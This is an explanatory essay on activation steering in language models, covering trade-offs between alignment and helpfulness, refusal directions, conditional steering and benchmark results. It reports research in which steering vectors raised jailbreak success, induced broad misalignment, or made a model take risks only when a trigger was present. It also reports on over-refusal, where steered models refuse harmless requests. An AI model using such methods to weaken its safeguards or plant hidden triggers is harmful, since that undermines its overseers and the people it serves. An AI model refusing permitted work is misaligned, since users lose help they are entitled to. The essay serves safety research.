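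Attention can also make a vector's effect depend on the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a trained vector, always added at the last token, that made a model take risks only if the prompt contained a certain trigger. The vector may make the last token attend to the trigger and copy something from it that favours risk. Without the trigger, there would be nothing to copy. The condition held on data like the training data, but both the vector and a LoRA update had poor accuracy on the test questions.

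### Accuracy can rise while safety falls

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and a vector for another trait, such as friendliness, happens to lower the log-odds of refusing by 4. The model from the first example now refuses 2% of harmful requests instead of 50%. It also almost never refuses harmless ones, and because 99% of requests are harmless, the share of requests it handles correctly rises from 97.7% to 99.0%.

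A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests would detect this, but it would miss the effect of the first offset, which added 4. Accuracy on that test is 74% with or without the offset, because the gain on harmful requests equals the loss on harmless ones.

An average can also combine opposite effects on similar inputs. Braun's vectors, for example, pushed a third of test questions the wrong way. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that vectors built by subtracting averages had the wrong sign at most layers on three of four tasks. A developer would probably notice that, but a vector that has a good average effect and fails on the same few inputs every time is harder to spot.

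### The part that a short code drops

Compressing an objective can have the same result. The following model of the problem uses illustrative numbers, not measurements of a language model. Suppose an objective consists of three independent numbers, drawn from normal distributions with mean zero and variances 4, 1 and 0.25. They might specify how formal to be, how long to make the answers, and how to treat one rare kind of request.

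For a single number like this, with variance σ² and an allowed average squared error of D, the rate-distortion function is

R = ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits

or zero if D is at least σ². With D = 0.25 for each part, the best code spends 2 bits on the first part, 1 on the second and none on the third. It drops the third part entirely, because guessing the average value of zero already gives an error of 0.25.

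Now suppose errors in the third part count 16 times as much, because the rare requests are dangerous. That part's weighted variance is then 16 × 0.25 = 4, so it needs as many bits as the first part.

| Part | Variance | Bits | Weight of errors | Weighted variance | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5.25 | 3 | – | 9 | 5 |

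The original 3-bit code explains 86% of the ordinary variance but only 50% of the weighted variance. With only 3 bits under the new weights, the best code assigns 1⅓ bits to the first part, ⅓ to the second and 1⅓ to the third. The weighted error in each part then rises from 0.25 to 0.63.

The two extra bits are tiny compared with the thousands a vector can store. In this model, the third part is lost because the distortion measure gives it too little weight, and a wider vector would not help. Training a steering vector to minimise average error creates the same incentive to drop parts that carry little weight, although it does not solve this coding problem. The parts of a real objective also depend on each other, since an exception can't be understood without the rule it modifies.

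### How strong should the offset be?

A developer who can't make an offset conditional can still choose its strength. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, studied this choice mathematically. They define alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly. They add vectors of length 1 in several layers and multiply all of them by the same strength r. Their theorems rest on three assumptions:

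- The final activation changes by a length of λr, in proportion to the strength.
- Per unit of that length, the change raises the score of every aligned answer by at least Δ relative to every misaligned answer.
- On unrelated questions, the change has a random effect on the scores of the likeliest answers, with a standard deviation of σ per unit of length.

By the first theorem, if alignment is B₀ without steering, then with steering it is at least

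tanh(Δλr/2 + arctanh B₀)

The main statement of the theorem leaves out the ½, but the proof includes it. Steering adds at least Δλr to the log-odds of an aligned answer, much as in the refusal example. Suppose the model gives an aligned answer 25% of the time, so that B₀ = −0.5, and Δλ = 1. A strength of 2.5 then raises the probability to at least 80% and alignment to at least 0.6. Wolf and colleagues describe the increase as linear, which holds in the middle of the curve but not near −1 and 1, where it flattens.

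Helpfulness falls for a different reason. Suppose the offset raises the score of one wrong answer by z and lowers the score of an equally likely one by z. Their probabilities relative to the right answer are multiplied by eᶻ and e⁻ᶻ, which average to about 1 + z²/2. The wrong answer that gains therefore gains slightly more than the other loses. With z = 0.1, the wrong answers become 0.5% more likely relative to the right one, and with z = 0.5, about 13%. This is where the quadratic comes from. The second theorem limits helpfulness to at most

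P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × α(1 − ε)(1 + (λσβr)²/2))

P₀ is the helpfulness without steering, and α and β depend on the question. The most likely answers in the third assumption have a total probability of 1 − ε. With ten such answers, the limit holds with probability at least 80%.

Because this is an upper limit, it shows that strong steering must eventually do damage, but not that weak steering is harmless. For example, with P₀ = 0.8, α = 0.25, ε = 0.1 and λσβ = 0.5, the limit starts at 0.95 and doesn't fall below the original 0.8 until r is above 5. The claim that weak steering does little damage therefore depends on the averaging argument and on experiments.

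Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist answers, and its chat version towards harmful and racist ones. In all four cases, a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the alignment score, with only a modest loss on MMLU exam questions. Performance on programming problems was also highest near zero steering and fell roughly as a parabola. The predicted shapes matched the results better than the predicted amounts did, since fitting the alignment curves gave values of Δλ between 0.5 and 3, while direct estimates from the activations gave 0.1 to 0.4.

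If alignment rises by a × r and helpfulness falls by b × r², where r is the vector's strength, the net benefit peaks at r = a/(2b) and falls to zero at r = a/b. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.04, for example, the best strength is 5, and above 10 the loss in helpfulness exceeds the gain in alignment. This assumes that a point of alignment is worth the same as a point of helpfulness, which the developer has to decide. It also assumes that alignment hasn't leveled off at these strengths.

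The third assumption doesn't cover the questions that matter most in the refusal example. A refusal vector probably doesn't have a random effect on "How do I kill a Python process?", because it looks like a harmful question. The vector should push the model towards refusing it, so the loss in log-odds grows in proportion to r even when r is small. An exam on law or genetics contains few such questions.

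### Putting a budget on unintended change

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, included unintended change in the design of the vector itself. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to split activations into 65,536 features and records how often each feature is active in a set of texts. The difference between two sets is the number of bits that a feature's state reveals, on average, about which set a text came from. If a feature is active 60% of the time in one set and 20% of the time in the other, that is

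H(0.4) − ½H(0.6) − ½H(0.2) ≈ 0.12 bits

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. The total over all features measures how far apart the two sets are.

The algorithm builds a vector one feature at a time, each time choosing the feature that brings the model's usual activations closest to those in the target texts. It skips any feature that would move the activations away from those in a set of general texts by more than a fixed amount. This limit applies to each choice separately, so it doesn't cap the total change that the finished vector causes.

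Morise tested this by having a model write a question about a given topic. The prompt didn't specify the kind of question, so the vector had to convey it. The table shows how often another language model recognised the intended kind with the vector and with a prompt that named it instead. Each vector score is the best achieved while the text stayed fluent and in the right format.

| Kind of question | Llama 3.1 8B: vector | Llama 3.1 8B: prompt | Gemma 2 9B: vector | Gemma 2 9B: prompt |
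|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 44% | 86% | 100% | 94% |
| Scope | 50% | 38% | 93% | 26% |
| Consequences | 97% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| Evidence | 85% | 55% | 100% | 91% |
| Alternatives | 90% | 77% | 94% | 91% |

The Gemma vectors in the table acted at layer 31. In general, stronger steering made the intended kind of question more common and the text less fluent. As steering increased in Llama, the text deteriorated soonest for questions about causes and evidence. Morise suggests this is because the model rarely produces such questions without steering, so the vector has to move it further from its usual behaviour.

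Scoring unintended change like this improves on tuning for the trait alone, but the measure cannot detect a lost condition. Suppose that in each of two sets of texts, a "harmful request" feature and a "refusal" feature are each active in half of the texts. The two features are always active together in the first set and never in the second. The model therefore refuses only harmful requests in the first set and only harmless ones in the second, but the measured difference is zero because each feature has the same frequency in both sets. Detecting the change would require counting combinations of features, or keeping a separate set of texts and budget for each condition.

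### Is refusal one direction or several?

Studies seem to disagree about how many directions refusal involves. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one direction captures refusals of harmful requests across different kinds of input. The direction for mistaken refusals varied with the task, such as translating a sentence or judging its sentiment, and these refusals needed more dimensions to describe. At one layer, the mistaken-refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-request direction, so a single vector that corrects one kind of refusal also disturbs the other.

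In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals for safety reasons with refusals due to a lack of knowledge. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts, each with one prompt for each kind of refusal and a matching prompt for each that the model should answer. The cosine similarity between the two refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. About 85–90% of each direction's squared length lay along a shared direction, and the rest was specific to one kind of refusal. A probe trained on safety refusals was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%.

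Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by training them instead of computing them from averages. They found multidimensional cones in which every direction controls refusal.

These results are easier to reconcile if one separates the decision to refuse from the reasons for it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, unqualified advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a human. Cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost orthogonal. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect of making the model refuse more often, including when it should have answered. In Gemma 2 9B, the direction for incomplete questions produced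 refusals on 92% of the prompts that called for one and 94% of those that didn't. The researchers had chosen the test prompts so that both figures were 50% without steering. The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals, with some leading to moral judgements and others to short expressions of confusion.

This comparison used steering strengths so high that most refusal rates were near 100%, which makes any two directions look alike. But Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths. Many different vectors can change one output, which also fits the earlier finding that behaviour doesn't identify a unique steering vector. One vector can raise or lower a model's tendency to refuse because that tendency is a single quantity, but deciding when to refuse takes information about the request.

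The same distinction explains why one vector can carry some very broad traits. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a single vector, computed from the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original, can cause misaligned behaviour across unrelated kinds of task. If a model represents a general tendency along one direction, a vector can presumably also convey a desirable general trait, such as more caution in everything. Because a broad trait can still be simple, much narrower objectives with conditions attached may be harder to convey.

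### Steering only under a condition

The obvious remedy is to add the offset only when the condition holds. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a method for doing this called *conditional activation steering*. It uses an ordinary steering vector and a condition vector, which points towards activations from the context where the steering should apply. The method adds the steering vector only if the cosine similarity between the current activation and the condition vector exceeds a threshold.

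In the refusal example, suppose such a gate opens for 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, regardless of how likely the model was to refuse them. The model then refuses 96% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones. The gate needs little extra storage, just one more vector and a threshold. How well it works depends mainly on how accurately it recognises the condition.

*GAPS* (2026) uses finer gates. One gate selects the activation dimensions that distinguish wanted from unwanted text, and another adjusts each of these dimensions only when its current value looks more typical of unwanted text than of wanted text.

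In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested how selective these methods are. For each of four models, they collected 50 requests that the model had answered but should have refused. A language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each request and 10 harmless ones that shared its structure or key words. The table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused, in that order.

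| Model | Unsteered | Fixed vector | Conditional steering | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 1.4 | 95.6 / 33.2 | 82.5 / 17.6 | 87.9 / 15.6 | 92.5 / 5.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 0.8 | 89.9 / 36.8 | 67.5 / 8.6 | 77.2 / 4.0 | 73.2 / 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 2.9 | 88.4 / 52.2 | 81.5 / 29.2 | 88.5 / 34.7 | 87.7 / 26.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 1.2 | 87.1 / 71.6 | 58.5 / 23.2 | 87.6 / 13.3 | 65.8 / 5.2 |

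AdaSteer varies the steering strength according to a signal of how harmful the request is. AlphaSteer learns how to scale the steering without changing ordinary behaviour.

The fixed vector on Llama behaved almost exactly as expected from the refusal example. After conversion from percentages to log-odds, its effect was an increase of about 2.8 for harmful requests and 3.6 for harmless ones, so it carried no useful condition. Conditional steering added 2.3 and 2.6 on the same model, which suggests that the gate barely distinguished between the two kinds of request. AlphaSteer on Qwen was much more selective, adding 2.9 and 1.5. These are log-odds of average rates, so they describe individual requests only roughly.

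The harmless requests here are deliberately close to harmful ones, so a typical user would see far fewer mistaken refusals. Even so, general tests barely detect the problem. Conditional steering lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, while refusals of these harmless requests rose by 26.3 points. Conversely, AlphaSteer hardly affected Mistral's answers to harmless requests but lowered its MMLU score by 10.3 points.

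### Side effects on safety

A vector for an unrelated trait can weaken refusal, as the invented friendliness vector did. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 4% to 42%. Across six models, such effects correlated with the overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. Adding a steering vector that has a negative component along that direction also lowers refusal.

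Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured the effect and tried to repair it. They steered three models towards corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, and tested each against seven kinds of attempt to obtain harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, on average and in the worst combination of trait and attempt.

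| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Known refusal direction removed from the vector | Learned direction removed from the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 / 43.5 | 35.0 / 63.5 | 33.6 / 61.4 | 15.7 / 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 / 20.6 | 26.8 / 59.5 | 18.8 / 35.9 | 7.5 / 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 / 4.7 | 12.5 / 51.2 | 10.8 / 51.4 | 2.3 / 8.3 |

For Llama, the average of 12.5% conceals a case in which more than half of the attempts succeeded.

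Removing the known refusal direction from the steering vector helped only a little. The paper's own method instead learns a direction u to remove, replacing the vector v with v − (u·v)u. It chooses u to restore refusals of harmful requests while limiting changes to the intended effect and any increase in mistaken refusals. The repaired vectors had on average 105% of the original effect in Qwen2.5 7B, 88% in Qwen2.5 14B and 113% in Llama. The harmful component was therefore largely separable from the useful one, and the repair still leaves a single vector no larger than the original.

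The limits were essential. When Li and Kasneci dropped both for one Llama vector, mistaken refusals rose by 50 percentage points and the intended effect reversed. Optimisation had produced the easy solution, a vector that makes the model refuse nearly everything. The method worked on three kinds of attempt left out of training, but there is no guarantee that it works on kinds that weren't tested.

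### Deciding whether a vector is enough

A developer can check whether an objective depends on context by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in the condition, as Son and colleagues did. The developer then measures how much the vector changes the log-odds of the behaviour for each prompt. If the change is the same for both prompts in a pair, the vector hasn't conveyed the condition. Changing the vector's strength or layer may fix this if the frozen layers can supply the condition. Otherwise, the developer needs a gate or an offset that depends on the activation.

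The number of parts that must hold together also matters, because separate scores don't show how often all the parts hold in the same reply. If each of an objective's ten parts holds in 95% of replies and the failures are independent, all ten hold in only about 60% of replies. Depending on how the failures overlap, the figure can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, so measuring it requires scoring all the parts on the same replies.

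One can test whether a model is already capable of a behaviour by prompting it with the full rule, including exceptions, and no vector. If the model follows the rule, a vector may only have to select something the weights already contain. This can still fail, as it did when Llama imitated Marie Curie poorly under steering. If the model can't follow the rule even with good examples, more training is probably a better choice than a vector.

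Measuring worst-case error requires a test that targets the exceptions. If they make up 1% of prompts, a random test of 500 prompts contains about five, and a vector that fails on all five can still score 99%. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of exceptions takes about 300 exceptions with no failures. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 30,000 prompts, so it is much easier to collect them directly. The exceptions should also come from more than one source. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested steering meant to reduce mistaken refusals and answers that are unfaithful to their sources. The steered models kept their general abilities and mostly behaved well on related prompts of the usual kind, but they consistently failed to behave well when the kind of prompt changed.
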